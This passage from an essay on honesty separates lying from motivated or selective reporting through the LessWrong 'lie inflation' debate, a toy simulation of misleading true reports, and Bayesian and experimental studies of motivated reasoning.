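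We can compare this with a case in which somebody does make a plan. Davidson discusses a columnist's claim that Ronald Reagan knew his agents were offering Iran arms in return for hostages, but lied to himself about it. Suppose Reagan did persuade himself that there was no such deal, and forgot he had ever known otherwise. He would not then have been lying when he denied it to investigators. But if he had persuaded himself so that the investigators would hear a sincere denial, he would have used his later self to repeat in good faith a claim he knew was false when he made the plan. Davidson does not claim to know whether this happened.

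In this imagined case, the messenger is sincere but the denial is still part of a dishonest scheme. The functional criterion gives a similar result when selection or habit replaces the plan. People who believe their own falsehoods can therefore be dishonest. Their final statement reports their belief accurately, but the dishonesty lies in how they came to hold it or why they kept it.

### Does pale skin intend to make vitamin D?

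A reader objected that Davis had stretched "intent" to cover every kind of optimisation. Pale skin helps people make vitamin D from sunlight. If it evolved for that reason, must we say that a pale man intends to make vitamin D, even if he has never heard of it? The reader also asked about timescales. If the atmosphere changed and the man's distant descendants evolved skin of a different colour, would they still be carrying out the same intention?

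As the objection shows, Davis's argument has a gap. Optimised behaviour needs a cause, but that cause need not be a present aim of the person behaving. Natural selection optimised the man's skin without his involvement. The same could be true of the father's anger. Threats may have helped our ancestors get their way, and this father may have inherited the tendency to make them without wanting to frighten his son into anything.

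Another reader defended Davis by appealing to the intentional stance, Dennett's method of predicting things by treating them as rational agents. On this view, we should attribute algorithmic intent to something only if doing so makes its behaviour much shorter to describe. Attributing intent doesn't help with skin, which we can predict just as well from its chemistry or from what it evolved to do. The rule that more sun produces more pigment is enough to predict even a tan, which darkens in summer and fades in winter.

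This gives the right answer about skin, but where it draws the line depends on what the observer knows. The son may best predict his father's shouting by assuming that his father wants to get his way. A psychologist who knew exactly which remarks set the father off might predict it equally well without mentioning any wish. It would be strange if the father lost an intention because someone else had learned more about him.

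We can make the line more stable by asking how the father would respond to new obstacles. Suppose the son stops reacting to shouting, and the father starts to sulk. When sulking fails, he becomes generous, and he stops being generous once the son gives in. We could predict all of this from a single aim, but not from a mechanism that only turned frustration into shouting. How the father would respond is a fact about him rather than about his observers. The line is still a matter of degree, because people vary in how many ways they find around an obstacle.

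The improved test probably excludes the predatory firefly, which may need only a rule for answering a certain flash with another. The firefly still counts as algorithmically deceptive, because that depends only on what its signals were selected for. The colleague's promises may also come from a misleading habit, and "intent" is too strong a word for that. We would have a better reason to speak of an aim if people stopped thanking the colleague for early dates and the colleague began to win their sympathy with equally convenient stories about unreliable suppliers.

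## How does this differ from asking whether lying is a distinct act?

Two people the colleague has let down could agree on every fact, including what went through the colleague's mind while promising the fifth date, and still argue over whether the promise was a lie. They would be arguing about what counts as a lie, or whether anything does. The functional criterion instead concerns which goal shaped what the colleague believed and said.

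*dialogue on appeals to consequences* uses an imaginary conversation to show that answering one question tells us little about the other. A charity announces that it saved 2,170 puppies from drowning and spent $1.2 million, or about $553 a puppy. Carter has checked with former employees and calculates that it saved 138. Quinn replies that the staff would never consciously lie. They may have done some motivated reasoning, Quinn says, but that is "totally different", and it is uncivil to call them dishonest.

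Suppose Quinn is right not to call the staff liars. If Carter's figure is correct, each puppy still cost about $8,700, and donors still need to know why the error favoured the charity and whether next year's figure will do the same. If Quinn gives in and calls the staff liars, donors still won't know whether the staff wanted money or praise, or how many of their other figures that desire affected.

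### What philosophers put into the word

The standard definition of lying requires the speaker to intend that the hearer believe what is said. This requirement is controversial because of *bald-faced lies*, which fool nobody and aren't meant to. In an example from the philosopher Thomas Carson, a student who has cheated denies it to a dean who knows the truth, because the dean punishes only students who confess. Many philosophers call the denial a lie. Carson therefore drops this requirement and instead requires the speaker to vouch for the truth of the statement.

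Ordinary speakers seem to treat lying as a matter of degree. In 1981 the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay gave people short stories that varied whether a statement was false, whether the speaker believed it was false, and whether the speaker meant to deceive. When people judged whether the speaker had lied, the speaker's belief counted most, followed by the intention to deceive and then the actual falsity of the statement. This suggests that intent matters to the ordinary concept of lying but is not strictly necessary.

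None of this affects what explains the student's denial, which is the wish to escape punishment.

Philosophers also distinguish lying from misleading. In a case from Jennifer Saul, Frieda has a severe peanut allergy, and George, who wants to kill her, has cooked her dinner in peanut oil. When she asks whether he put any peanuts in it, he truthfully says no. Saul accepts that George misled Frieda without lying, but denies that this is any better than falsely telling her the meal was safe. The two answers are also equivalent under the functional criterion, because George would choose either one to give her a false belief.

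Harry Frankfurt's account of *bullshit* is closer to the functional criterion because it concerns what guides a speaker, not what the speaker thinks of a particular sentence. A liar has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter says whatever suits the purpose without caring whether it is true. Ben Hoffman's marketing company, which keeps the slogans that sell and never investigates why they work, fits this description well.

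Frankfurt contrasts the liar with the bullshitter, who is indifferent to the truth. A colleague who lets the wish to please decide an estimate may not be indifferent, since someone can do this while caring about getting dates right and feeling awful after each missed deadline. The functional criterion covers all three because it does not depend on any particular attitude to the truth.

### A quarrel over one word

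The dispute that made LessWrong writers separate these questions began in 2019 with an essay by Jessica Taylor ("Jessicata" in the debate mentioned earlier). She argued that money and status were pushing people to predict that artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that can do most human intellectual work, would arrive soon. One of her examples was the Human Brain Project. Its founder predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain within ten years, and the European Union gave it 1.3 billion euros.

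Taylor called the predictions a "scam" and said people were being duped into believing a lie, but she did not think most of those involved were consciously lying. She meant deception that people hide from their own attention, for instance through motivated reasoning.

She criticised what shaped the predictions, which could have been biased and still right. Six years later, a reader who had shared her scepticism wrote that AI's boosters, whatever their incentives, had been correct in 2019 that people were underrating AI.

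Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, objected to the vocabulary. He wrote that Taylor would be offended if he called her a liar who was trying to scam her readers, then retreated to saying that she was sincere but probably biased like everyone else. Taylor replied that she didn't know how conscious Bernie Madoff was of lying when he ran his vast pyramid scheme, but that such schemes work the same way regardless. Another reader added that Charles Ponzi had started with a plausible plan to make money from price differences, and may have been too committed to stop by the time he found that costs made it impractical.

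Alexander then wrote an essay against what he called "lie inflation", arguing that "lie" should be kept for statements the speaker knows to be false. Everyone reasons with some bias, he argued, so if biased statements are lies, the word no longer distinguishes some statements from others. He also thought people would apply the word selectively, calling their opponents liars while excusing the same bias in their friends as an ordinary human failing. Finally, he expected the broader use to make everyone angrier. He said he was willing to listen to someone who suggested that he was biased, but would become defensive if the same person called him a liar.

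Zack M. Davis replied that a word does need to exclude something, but that Taylor's use of "lie" excluded plenty. Taylor confirmed this in the ensuing discussion. She counted subconscious intentions as intentions, but did not think that anything could lie without aiming at some result, so the speaker who slipped on 57 was not lying in her sense.

Alexander wrote that the disagreement involves three states (intentional deception, unintentional deception and complete honesty) but only two short labels for them.

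| State | Alexander's label | Taylor's label |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional deception | Lie | Lie |
| Unintentional deception | Not a lie | Lie |
| Complete honesty | Not a lie | Not a lie |

He thought his grouping matched how the average person speaks. He agreed that unintentional deception is very bad, but said the word "bias" already covers it. Taylor replied that she did not think ordinary usage should settle the matter, because it can preserve popular confusions.

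The functional criterion separates complete honesty from the other two states, as Taylor does. But Alexander could accept the criterion and say "biased" where Taylor says "lying". They could then agree about which statements to distrust and why, while still disagreeing about whether to call it lying.

### Four ways of being late

One reader thought that both sides had misdescribed ordinary usage, and gave four examples of excuses and promises from people who are running late:

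1. Someone works out an excuse for their boss, that they were talking to another boss, and knows that it's untrue.
2. Someone says they will arrive in 10 minutes when it will take 20. They don't think of this as lying, but if a friend asked them privately, with nothing at stake, they would immediately say 20.
3. Someone says 10 minutes and would say the same in private. If they examined their estimate, they would start to notice things they had left out, and perhaps places where a wish had influenced them.
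4. Someone says 10 minutes after estimating carefully and in good faith, and is wrong.

The reader counted the first two as lies and the other two as honest. On this view, most people require a liar to have easy access to the right answer, but not to be conscious of lying at that moment.

If this is correct, the ordinary boundary divides Alexander's "unintentional deception" in two. Asking the colleague for an estimate in private, as suggested earlier, could then show whether they lied. If they say "Wednesday" at once, the promise of Friday belongs with the second case. If they still say "Friday" and start to doubt it only after going through the remaining tasks, it belongs with the third.

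The functional criterion also counts the third case as dishonest, because a wish has affected the estimate, even though the speaker has no better estimate ready. Only the fourth case is a plain honest error. The private question may settle whether the colleague lied, but it can't clear them of dishonesty under this criterion, because a person who gives the same convenient answer in private may have persuaded themselves first.

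### Can a definition be wrong because it makes people angry?

Davis's main objection is to Alexander's argument from anger. He imagines a man, Elijah, whose statements leave the people who trust him worse at predicting what will happen, when he could reasonably have avoided this. Someone proposes defining lying so that Elijah isn't a liar, because the accusation would upset him. Davis replies that the new definition would not make Elijah's statements any less deceptive. Elijah's anger might be a reason to keep quiet about him, but it isn't evidence about what he did.

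Alexander answered that an appeal to consequences is a fallacy only when the question is one of fact. If someone plans to build a house on a cliff, "it might fall down" is a good objection. The designer of a programming language might reasonably drop a rule that every line must end in a semicolon, because people will forget the semicolons and their programs will crash. Reality limits what our words can usefully mean but leaves some choices open, and he argued that we can judge those choices only by their effects.

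Other readers tested this on particular words. One pointed out that people decide whether something should be a crime partly by asking what would happen if it were one. Another replied that lawmakers can make an act stop being a crime by deciding that it isn't one, but deciding that a statement isn't deceptive doesn't stop it from deceiving people.

"Danger" is a harder example. Almost everything is slightly dangerous, and danger has no natural starting point, so someone has to choose where to start using the word. Davis accepted this, but he objected to withholding the word from a hazard to spare people fear, because they would be no safer and would lose a way to talk about the risk. He also compared a language to a map that many people draw together. If each person may falsify part of the map for private advantage, it fills with errors. Since they want different advantages, accuracy is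 the one aim they can easily agree on.

Davis and Alexander are each right about a different kind of consequence. Davis cares about whether a definition causes listeners to misunderstand a speaker, because that makes their beliefs less accurate. Alexander's point about anger is partly about accuracy too, because people who feel insulted are less likely to take in the evidence that comes with the insult. Sparing Elijah's feelings is also a benefit, but it doesn't affect how well the word describes him.

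It also matters when people choose what "lie" means. In *dialogue on appeals to consequences*, Carter ends by accepting that a community may consider consequences when it sets general rules, such as rules about privacy, but not when its members are arguing over a particular fact. Settling what "lie" will mean for everyone is more like setting a rule, while changing the meaning after somebody has accused Elijah is more like changing the verdict. So Alexander may use his argument to set the rule, but Davis is right to object if anyone uses it to acquit Elijah.

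Alexander also worried that an accuser could switch definitions, by showing that someone is a liar in the wide sense, which may involve nothing more than bias, and then treating them as a liar in the narrow one. Davis pointed out that a defender can do the reverse, and use the narrow definition to make a serious deception sound like a common weakness. He cites Ruby Bloom's description of a former workplace. When clients asked whether the product could do something, the firm told them that it already did and that several other clients were using the feature successfully, when neither was true. The firm also invited others to join an "existing" trial in which they would have been the first participants. When Bloom objected, the answer was that no one wants to be first, so you have to say that. Bloom thinks the staff had also persuaded themselves that they weren't lying.

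Most of these statements were lies even in the narrow sense, because the staff knew whether the feature existed. Refusing to call a statement a lie doesn't change whether the speaker knows it is false.

### How common is conscious intent?

Davis's second objection, which he calls more speculative, is that the usual definition of lying may rest on a false theory of human psychology. He borrows an invented word from the philosopher Roderick Long, "zaxlebax", which means "a metallic sphere, like the Washington Monument". The monument is a stone obelisk, so anyone who uses the word this way is committed to a mistake. Davis suggests that "lie" may have the same defect, in that people define it as a false statement made with conscious intent to deceive but apply it mostly to people who say convenient things without checking them.

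Davis takes his example from an essay Alexander wrote in 2014. A politician claimed that his opponent had voted with President Obama's economic policies 97 per cent of the time. The figure actually covered votes of every kind, and members of Congress usually agree with a president of their own party more than 90 per cent of the time. Alexander called the claim a lie. Davis asks how Alexander could rule out that the politician, or whoever on his staff found the figure, had misread it because it was so useful.

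This shows that Alexander didn't always follow his own definition, but not that conscious lies are rare, a claim Davis says he won't argue for in the essay. Alexander replied that guilty criminals often say they are innocent, and that we would need a word for such statements even if they were uncommon. He seems right. A definition that few things satisfy isn't confused in the way that "zaxlebax" is. The confusion arises only if people also insist that the politician's claim is a typical lie without finding out what he knew.

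A narrow category of lying is also useful in practice. One participant in the wider debate argued that a motivated reasoner will throw out inconvenient data, with a plausible excuse, but will never make data up, while a deliberate liar will do either if they can get away with it. If this is true, someone who suspects only motivated reasoning can trust the figures in a report and worry only about any that were left out.

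Another participant thought that this exaggerated how much planning goes into lying. They said their own lies were usually reflexes, such as the answer to "do I look fat in this?", though they could catch themselves during the lie or afterwards. The difference in range is real at the extremes, since forging a year of accounts requires planning, but many everyday lies involve no more planning than a biased estimate does.

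### Misleading someone with true reports

The examples so far depend on guesses about what somebody was thinking. Davis avoided such guesses by writing a few lines of code in which one program reports what it has observed and another forms expectations from the reports.

The first program observes a long series of random numbers from 1 to 4. A 1 comes up with probability 0.5, a 2 with probability 0.25, a 3 with probability 0.1875 and a 4 with probability 0.0625. In 1,600 draws we should expect about 800 ones, 400 twos, 300 threes and 100 fours. The listening program does not see the draws, so it counts the first program's reports and assumes that future draws will follow the proportions in those reports.

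If the reporter passes on everything, the listener ends up with almost exactly the right probabilities. If the reporter always says "4", the listener becomes certain that every draw is a 4. Most of those reports are false, and a person who knowingly made them would be lying. Davis's other two reporters never make a false report.

One of them reports every 4 but only a random fifth of the other numbers. Out of 1,600 draws, it reports all 100 fours, along with about 160 ones, 80 twos and 60 threes. A quarter of these 400 reports are fours, so the listener gives a 4 a probability of 0.25.

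The other reporter reports every draw, but says "one or four" whenever it sees a 1 or a 4. The listener receives about 900 such reports and, having no reason to prefer either number, counts about 450 as ones and 450 as fours.

| Outcome | True probability | Listener's estimate after selective reports | Listener's estimate after merged reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
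| 3 | 0.1875 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

If the listener plans for another 1,600 draws, it will expect 400 fours after the selective reports, or 450 after the merged ones, but about 100 will come up.

Davis then imagines the listener as a woman whose life's work depends on this estimate, and each reporter as a supplier who sells her something she needs in proportion to the number of fours. When her plans collapse, she accuses the supplier of lying. The selective reporter sincerely replies that everything he told her was true. The one who merged the categories replies, just as sincerely, that he reported everything he saw and can define a word any way he wants.

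Neither supplier has lied in the narrow sense, since neither said anything he believed to be false. Alexander and Taylor disagreed about whether we should stretch the word to cover them. *On Lies and Liars* defines a liar as someone who predictably leaves people more wrong over time, even if each sentence is true, so both suppliers would count as liars. The woman's estimate is equally far off whichever definition we use.

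However, the numbers alone don't show that the suppliers are dishonest. A faulty sensor could drop four fifths of the readings below 4 and produce the same reports. To apply the functional criterion, we also need to know that the suppliers sell more when she expects more fours, and we need some reason to think that this is why they report as they do. One such reason would be that they had tried several ways of reporting and kept the one that brought in the most orders.

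Merging categories differs from selective reporting in what a well-informed listener can do about it, although one reader doubted that they differ, since in each case the reporter gives only part of the evidence. Suppose the woman learns that the selective reporter passes on only a fifth of the lower numbers. She can multiply his 160 ones, 80 twos and 60 threes by five, which gives 800, 400 and 300, and compare these with his 100 fours to recover the true proportions. If she learns how the other supplier merges his categories, she will know that 900 draws were ones or fours, but she still can't tell from the reports how many were fours.

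Another reader suggested that she should have asked each supplier whether she could work out the frequency of fours from his reports. A supplier who said yes would be either lying or too incompetent to rely on. This is good advice, and it shows how a rule against lying can be useful. A direct question can force someone who has been misleading people with true statements to either lie outright or give himself away. But she would only think to ask if she already suspected something.

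### Rules about single sentences

Eliezer Yudkowsky once recommended a "wizard's oath" never to say anything literally false. He suggested that people who kept asking themselves whether each statement was literally true would learn to escape their own half-truths. In *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful*, Davis argues that a speaker under pressure might instead learn to mislead people without lying.

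Davis takes his example from Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, in which a government science institute wants to discredit a new alloy. He imagines a young scientist who has taken the oath and whose career depends on writing a damaging report, although every available test shows that the metal is better than steel. The scientist writes that a sudden crack may appear after a period of heavy use. He checks whether this is literally true and decides that it is, because a crack may appear. He adds that nobody can entirely rule out some unknown molecular reaction, which is also true. The finished report will frighten the public away from a good metal, even though every sentence in it has passed his check for literal truth.

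Davis notes that the scientist's question is ambiguous. He might be asking whether a sentence is true on some possible interpretation, which is an easy test to pass, or whether it is true as his readers will understand it. Readers will take the sentence about the crack to mean that the institute has found some reason to expect one. If the scientist had asked whether that was true, he would have had to delete the sentence. So the oath can work here, but only if he is already trying to inform his readers.

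The weaker version of the oath still limits the harm a speaker can do. Davis accepts that an enemy who can only choose among damaging truths is more constrained than one who can make things up. The scientist can't report a crack that never appeared. A reader who knew how badly the institute wanted to condemn the alloy might even conclude that it must be excellent, if this was the worst they could find.

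Alexander makes a related claim about journalism in *Sorry, I Still Think I Am Right About The Media*. Using "lie" in the narrow sense, he argues that news outlets very rarely make up facts, even when they mislead their readers. He says they mislead by reporting some true facts and leaving out others that would change their meaning. One of his examples is a *New York Times* article that correctly reported that an Iraqi defector claimed to have worked on secret weapons sites under Saddam Hussein, and that government experts thought his information seemed reliable. Later reporting suggested that the defector had lied, perhaps to get an American visa, and that intelligence officials at least suspected it.

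Alexander says the newspaper did not lie, but he doesn't know whether its failure to look harder was honest or motivated. The functional criterion is meant to answer that question, and knowing that the article contained no lie doesn't help him answer it.

Some of his other cases are less convincing. The website Infowars used an FBI table to suggest that the shooting at Sandy Hook school never happened, because the table listed no murders in the town that year. The murders were missing because the table relied on reports from local police, and the state police had investigated the shooting. Alexander counts this as a true fact used in a misleading way. But the site's headline claimed the FBI said no one had been killed, which is more than the table showed. As one of his readers pointed out, the site had also claimed that the bereaved parents were actors, which led to a defamation verdict of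 $965 million. Even careful people can disagree about where misleading use of facts ends and fabrication begins.

Davis's argument is a problem for the functional criterion too. He says that everything people say is partly optimised for something other than informing the listener, since even someone who says only true things tends to choose flattering ones. If that is enough to make someone dishonest, everyone is dishonest all the time, and Alexander's complaint about a word that excludes nothing applies to "dishonest" as well as "lie".

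The amount of selection matters, and his own model can be used to measure it. Suppose a reporter passes on every 4 and nine tenths of the other numbers, instead of a fifth of them. Out of 1,600 draws, the listener hears about 100 fours and 1,350 other numbers, and will expect about 110 fours in the next 1,600. That is an error of 10, compared with 300 for the supplier. Most of us probably select slightly in this way when we talk about our own lives, and our friends can still rely fairly well on what we tell them. A criterion that ranks speakers by how far another goal distorts their listeners' expectations is therefore useful even if every speaker causes some distortion.

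### Lies that serve accuracy

If the two questions are independent, there should be lies that serve accuracy as well as true statements that don't. Such lies are unusual but possible. Suppose a patient asks a doctor about a risk of one in ten million. The doctor knows from experience that this patient takes any mention of risk to mean about one in a hundred, and that explaining the number doesn't help. She says that there is no risk. She believes this is false and intends the patient to believe it, so she is lying in the narrow sense. But she chose the sentence because it would leave the patient with a more accurate estimate than the truth would.

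The table classifies statements by what shaped them, and leaves aside how the speakers formed their own beliefs.

| | Accuracy shaped the statement | Another goal shaped the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Lie in the narrow sense | The doctor tells the patient that there is no risk | An insurance salesman recommends a policy he knows to be useless |
| Not a lie | A speaker says that 57 is prime, and drops the claim when corrected | A supplier reports every 4 and a fifth of the other numbers |

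The salesman's own beliefs may follow the evidence closely. He has to understand the policy well to know that it is useless, and he might give his sister excellent advice about it. Only what he tells his customers fails the functional criterion. The colleague believed in each deadline, and the fault lies in how they came to believe it. An investigator could show that the salesman lied by finding a letter in which he admitted what he knew. There may be no such letter from the colleague, because they may never have known that the date was wrong.

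## How can a motivated error be told from an honest one?

Without a letter showing what the colleague knew, an investigator has to infer the motive from how the colleague's estimates change as news comes in. Economists and political scientists have the same problem when they study voters, debaters and people who divide money with a charity. They usually work out how far a piece of news should move someone who only wants to be accurate, then look for people who end up closer to the conclusion they would like than such a person would.

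### How far should news move a belief?

The calculation is easiest with odds. A credence of 0.75 is the same as odds of 3 to 1, because the claim is three times as likely to be true as false. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of news is how many times more probable that news is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising credences, multiplies the odds before the news by the likelihood ratio to give the odds after it. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and a motive can then enter as one more term:

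ln(odds after) = ln(odds before) + ln(likelihood ratio) + *m*.

For an agent that seeks only accuracy, *m* is zero. Thaler (2020) uses a model of this form in *The Fake News Effect*, in which motivated people act as if they had received an extra piece of evidence for what they want to be true. The size of *m* depends on how much more attractive one conclusion is than the other and on how susceptible the person is to that attraction.

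Suppose, using invented numbers, that the colleague thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of finishing by Friday and is waiting for a message from a supplier. The message has a 75 per cent chance of being good if Friday is feasible and a 25 per cent chance if it is not. Good and bad messages are therefore equally likely, and their likelihood ratios are 3 and 1/3. A colleague with no motive moves to 75 per cent after a good message or 25 per cent after a bad one.

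If the wish to please adds a motive term of ln 2, the odds double whether the message is good or bad. They become 3 × 2 = 6 after a good message, a credence of 86 per cent, and 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 after a bad one, a credence of 40 per cent.

Without the motive, the two possible results average 50 per cent, the colleague's starting credence. The average should match the starting credence for any news. The probability of good news, multiplied by the credence that should follow it, is the probability that the news is good and the claim is true. The same goes for bad news. Adding the two gives the probability that the claim is true, so the credence someone expects to have after the news must equal the credence they have now.

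The motivated colleague breaks this rule. Good news raises their credence from 50% to 86%, but bad news lowers it only to 40%, so the average is 63% instead of 50%. An observer can notice this without knowing whether Friday is feasible, and can apply the same rule to anything that reports probabilities, including a language model.

### Honest agents with the same beliefs

This is difficult because the rule concerns what the agent expects, and an honest agent may expect the wrong things. Dana, for example, has no wish to please anyone. She has the same job and the same supplier as the motivated colleague, but she misjudges how the supplier behaves. She thinks a good message has a probability of 0.375 if Friday is feasible and 0.0625 if it is not. For her, a good message therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.375 ÷ 0.0625 = 6, and a bad one has a ratio of 0.625 ÷ 0.9375 = 2/3. She moves to 86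 per cent or 40 per cent, as the motivated colleague does. But she has followed the rule, because she expects a good message only 22 per cent of the time, and by her own reckoning her average credence after the message is 50 per cent.

Omar judges the supplier correctly but was more hopeful to begin with. His odds started at 2 to 1. A good message takes them to 6 to 1 as well, and a bad one takes them to 2 to 3 as well.

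| | Credence before the message | Chance they give to a good message | Credence after a good message | Credence after a bad message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague with no motive | 50% | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| Colleague who wishes to please | 50% | 50% | 86% | 40% |
| Dana, who misjudges the supplier | 50% | 22% | 86% | 40% |
| Omar, who starts more hopeful | 67% | 58% | 86% | 40% |

Someone who sees only the last two columns can't tell the motivated colleague from Dana or Omar. It helps to ask them beforehand how often they expect good news, since Dana will say about one time in five, and to keep a long record. Over 100 similar jobs, Dana expects about 22 good messages and will receive about 50, far too many to be luck. If she cares about accuracy, she will correct her view of the supplier and from then on move to 75 or 25 per cent. Omar will find that he finishes only half of the jobs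 he gave 67 per cent. If either of them ignores such a record for years, and the mistake keeps suiting them, "honest error" no longer describes it well.

A short record is very weak evidence about whether an error is motivated. Even if Dana were right about the supplier, she would receive at least two good messages out of four about 21 per cent of the time. Most accusations of bias concern one claim and a few pieces of news.

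The political scientist Andrew Little gives a general version of Omar's case in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* (2021). He models people who care both about accuracy and about reaching a particular conclusion. Each of them has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", an agent with no preferred conclusion who would hold the same beliefs after any evidence. A motivated person and an honest one can therefore respond to news in the same way, so comparing how Democrats and Republicans respond can neither detect a motive nor rule one out.

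Little's equivalence between a motive and a different starting point fits a motive that raises the odds of the favoured conclusion once, at the start. A motive that acts on every new piece of evidence distorts belief much more. Suppose the claim is false, so that three messages in every four are bad. Each set of four then multiplies an honest agent's odds by 3 × (1/3)³ = 1/9. If a motive doubles the odds only at the start, the agent's credence still falls to about 2 per cent after eight messages. If the motive doubles the odds after every message, each set of four multiplies them by 16/9, and after forty messages the agent gives odds of about 315 to 1 in favour of the false claim.

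In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2025) draw a similar distinction. They think a motive that affects only a person's starting point is nearly impossible to detect with any experiment. They also consider it less of a problem, since people who differ only in their starting points will eventually agree if they see enough evidence.

### Whom is it reasonable to trust?

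The supplier's message was simple because the only question was how often such messages come. In politics and science, people must also decide whether to believe the source, and they may do this by comparing its claims with what they already think.

People can look biased when they are only applying Bayes' rule. Suppose a believer gives a claim a 90 per cent chance of being true and a sceptic gives it 10 per cent. Both think a reporter is equally likely to be perfectly reliable or to be guessing at random. The reporter then says the claim is false. The believer thinks a reliable reporter would probably have said it was true, so their trust in the reporter falls from 50 to 17 per cent, while the sceptic's rises to 64 per cent. The believer still becomes less confident in the claim, as they should, going from 90 to 75 per cent. An onlooker may well call this bias, because each person seems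 to trust whoever agrees with them.

Lilley and Wheaton (2024) warn that it can be rational to discard information that is far from what one already believes. According to Little and Nunnari, they compared how people respond to information presented as fact and as hypothesis. People changed their beliefs less when the information was presented as fact, especially if it was unfavourable. Motivated reasoning would produce this pattern, because people have less reason to resist a hypothesis. However, people can also doubt a factual report in a way that they can't doubt something they have agreed to suppose.

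Judging evidence by one's existing beliefs can keep a person in error even when no wish is involved. The Cultural Cognition Project, a research group that studies how values affect judgements of fact, notes that someone who judged evidence only by their existing beliefs would never change their mind. If they also used some independent standard, they would reach the truth, but slowly. In practice, this habit is hard to tell from motivated reasoning because most people already believe what they would like to be true.

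Neil Levy gives trust an even larger role in *Bad Beliefs* (2022), which discusses people who reject what the relevant experts say about climate change, evolution or vaccines, although the experts' view is widely available. Levy argues that, in central cases, such beliefs come from wholly rational processes that have received misleading evidence, whereas psychologists often explain them by biases or a need for certainty. He compares people with these beliefs to a tourist who gets lost because pranksters have altered the map from the tourist office. The tourist read the map correctly and had no reason to suspect it.

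Levy's argument depends on *higher-order evidence*, his term for evidence about how reliable other evidence is and how other people are responding to it. People rely on cues such as whether a speaker seems to be an expert, how many others agree, and whether the speaker shares their values. Those who reject climate science use the same cues as those who accept it, but the cues lead them to unreliable sources. Under the functional criterion, their error is honest, and any dishonesty belongs to whoever made the cues misleading. Levy therefore mainly proposes improving people's surroundings, for instance by making it harder for non-experts to look like experts.

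One of these cues is shared values. It can be sensible to trust people who share yours, because they have less reason to mislead you, but it is also pleasant to believe them, so either reason could explain the trust. As with deference in general, we can tell the two explanations apart when the cue no longer provides information. If there is no expert to defer to and no crowd to follow, a person who trusts for Levy's reasons should have no preference between a welcome message and an unwelcome one.

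### News that should change nothing

Thaler's experiment creates this situation. In one of its questions, participants learned that the American murder rate was 54 per million in 2008, before Barack Obama became president. They then guessed the rate in 2016, giving a number they thought was as likely to be too high as too low. Next, they saw a message saying that the true answer was higher, or lower, than their guess. The message came at random from "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong, and participants estimated the probability that the source was True News.

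A participant who had given an honest middle guess could learn nothing about the source from the message. They thought the answer equally likely to be higher or lower than their guess, so they should have considered True News equally likely to send either message, and Fake News too. The believer and the sceptic disagreed about the reporter because they started at 90 and 10 per cent, but everyone in this experiment started at 50, so neither message should have affected their trust in the source.

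Thaler ran the study in June 2018 with Americans from an online labour market. Of the 987 who passed attention checks, the main analysis covers the 897 who preferred one party. They rated messages on nine political topics, including crime, refugees, climate change and gun laws. More accurate answers gave them a better chance of winning a $10 bonus. On average, they thought a message favouring their party's view was 9.1 percentage points more likely to be True News than a message against it (standard error 0.6). The effect appeared in eight of the nine topics taken separately. Trust in messages on neutral topics, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. Thaler replicated the result a year later, having registered his main hypotheses in advance.

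The motive is real but weak. The average rating was 57 per cent, so a gap of 9 points means roughly 62 per cent for welcome messages and 53 per cent for unwelcome ones. In the model, the motive multiplied the odds by about 1.2 in the direction the participant liked for both kinds of message, compared with 2 in the supplier example.

Participants also trusted Fake News more than True News, by 6 points. This makes sense if their original guesses were too favourable to their own side. Someone who guessed too low because they wanted a low answer would prefer to be told that the answer was even lower, and that message could come only from Fake News.

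Half the participants gave a second guess, and they followed the message more often when it favoured their party. If people were only cheering for their party, they would have had no reason to move further towards their favourite answer after stating it once. The first guesses may also have been hasty, and seeing the question again may have reminded people of their real, more partisan opinions. Thaler found that people spent almost the same time on welcome messages (14.6 seconds) as on unwelcome ones (14.8), which counts against this explanation but does not rule it out.

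The result counts against the view that trust and misleading evidence explain everything. It is compatible with Levy's claim about central cases, since a weak pull of this kind might account for only a small part of the opposition to vaccines. It also does not fully establish dishonesty under the functional criterion, because in Thaler's model people lean towards attractive beliefs without this serving any purpose. If he is right, the false belief may be a by-product, as it was for Beth, who enjoyed looking at photographs of her father.

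The experiment is also weak evidence about any one participant. The direction of the message, the topic, its place in the experiment and the participant's background together explained about 5 per cent of the variation in ratings. A Republican who rated a welcome message at 7 in 10 might have given an unwelcome one the same rating.

### Mistakes that pay

Another way to avoid arguments about priors and trust is to use a task with an obvious right answer. *Motivated Errors* (Exley and Kessler, 2024) studied whether people become confused more often when confusion gives them an excuse. A working-paper version reports three sets of experiments with 5,432 participants. People made addition errors when the errors could justify selfish choices, and these errors disappeared when the experimenters removed the selfish motive.

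In one experiment described by the news site Quartz, participants chose between keeping a sum of money and giving money to several charities. They kept it more often if they also learned that one of the charities would receive 0 cents. Adding the zero was easy and didn't change the total, but it gave participants a possible excuse for not giving.

The harder tasks tested for *correlation neglect*, which means counting reports that repeat each other as if they were independent, and *anchoring*, which means relying too much on the first number one sees. Selfish motives made these errors worse in some conditions and reduced them in others. This is evidence that money didn't merely distract people, because distraction should have led to more mistakes whether or not the mistakes helped them.

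This design comes closest of the three to the functional criterion, because participants made the same kind of error only when it served a goal. It doesn't show whether they believed their own sums. Some may really have been confused, while others may have known the answer and relied on the error passing as an honest mistake. The criterion counts both groups as dishonest, but only the first deceived themselves.

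Suppose 5 people in 100 get a sum wrong when they have nothing to gain from the error, and 15 in 100 get it wrong when the error lets them keep money. The experimenter can conclude that the motive caused about 10 of the 15 errors, but can't tell from the answers which ones. The other 5 people would have made the same mistake without the motive, though they profited just as much. Accusing all 15 of dishonesty would therefore mean falsely accusing about 5 people.

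### Arguing for an assigned side

Partisans differ in many ways besides what they want to believe, including what they have read and whom they know. Merola therefore argues in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that a clean test must change the motive and keep everything else the same. Competitive debating does this routinely, because the organisers assign debaters at random to argue for or against a motion.

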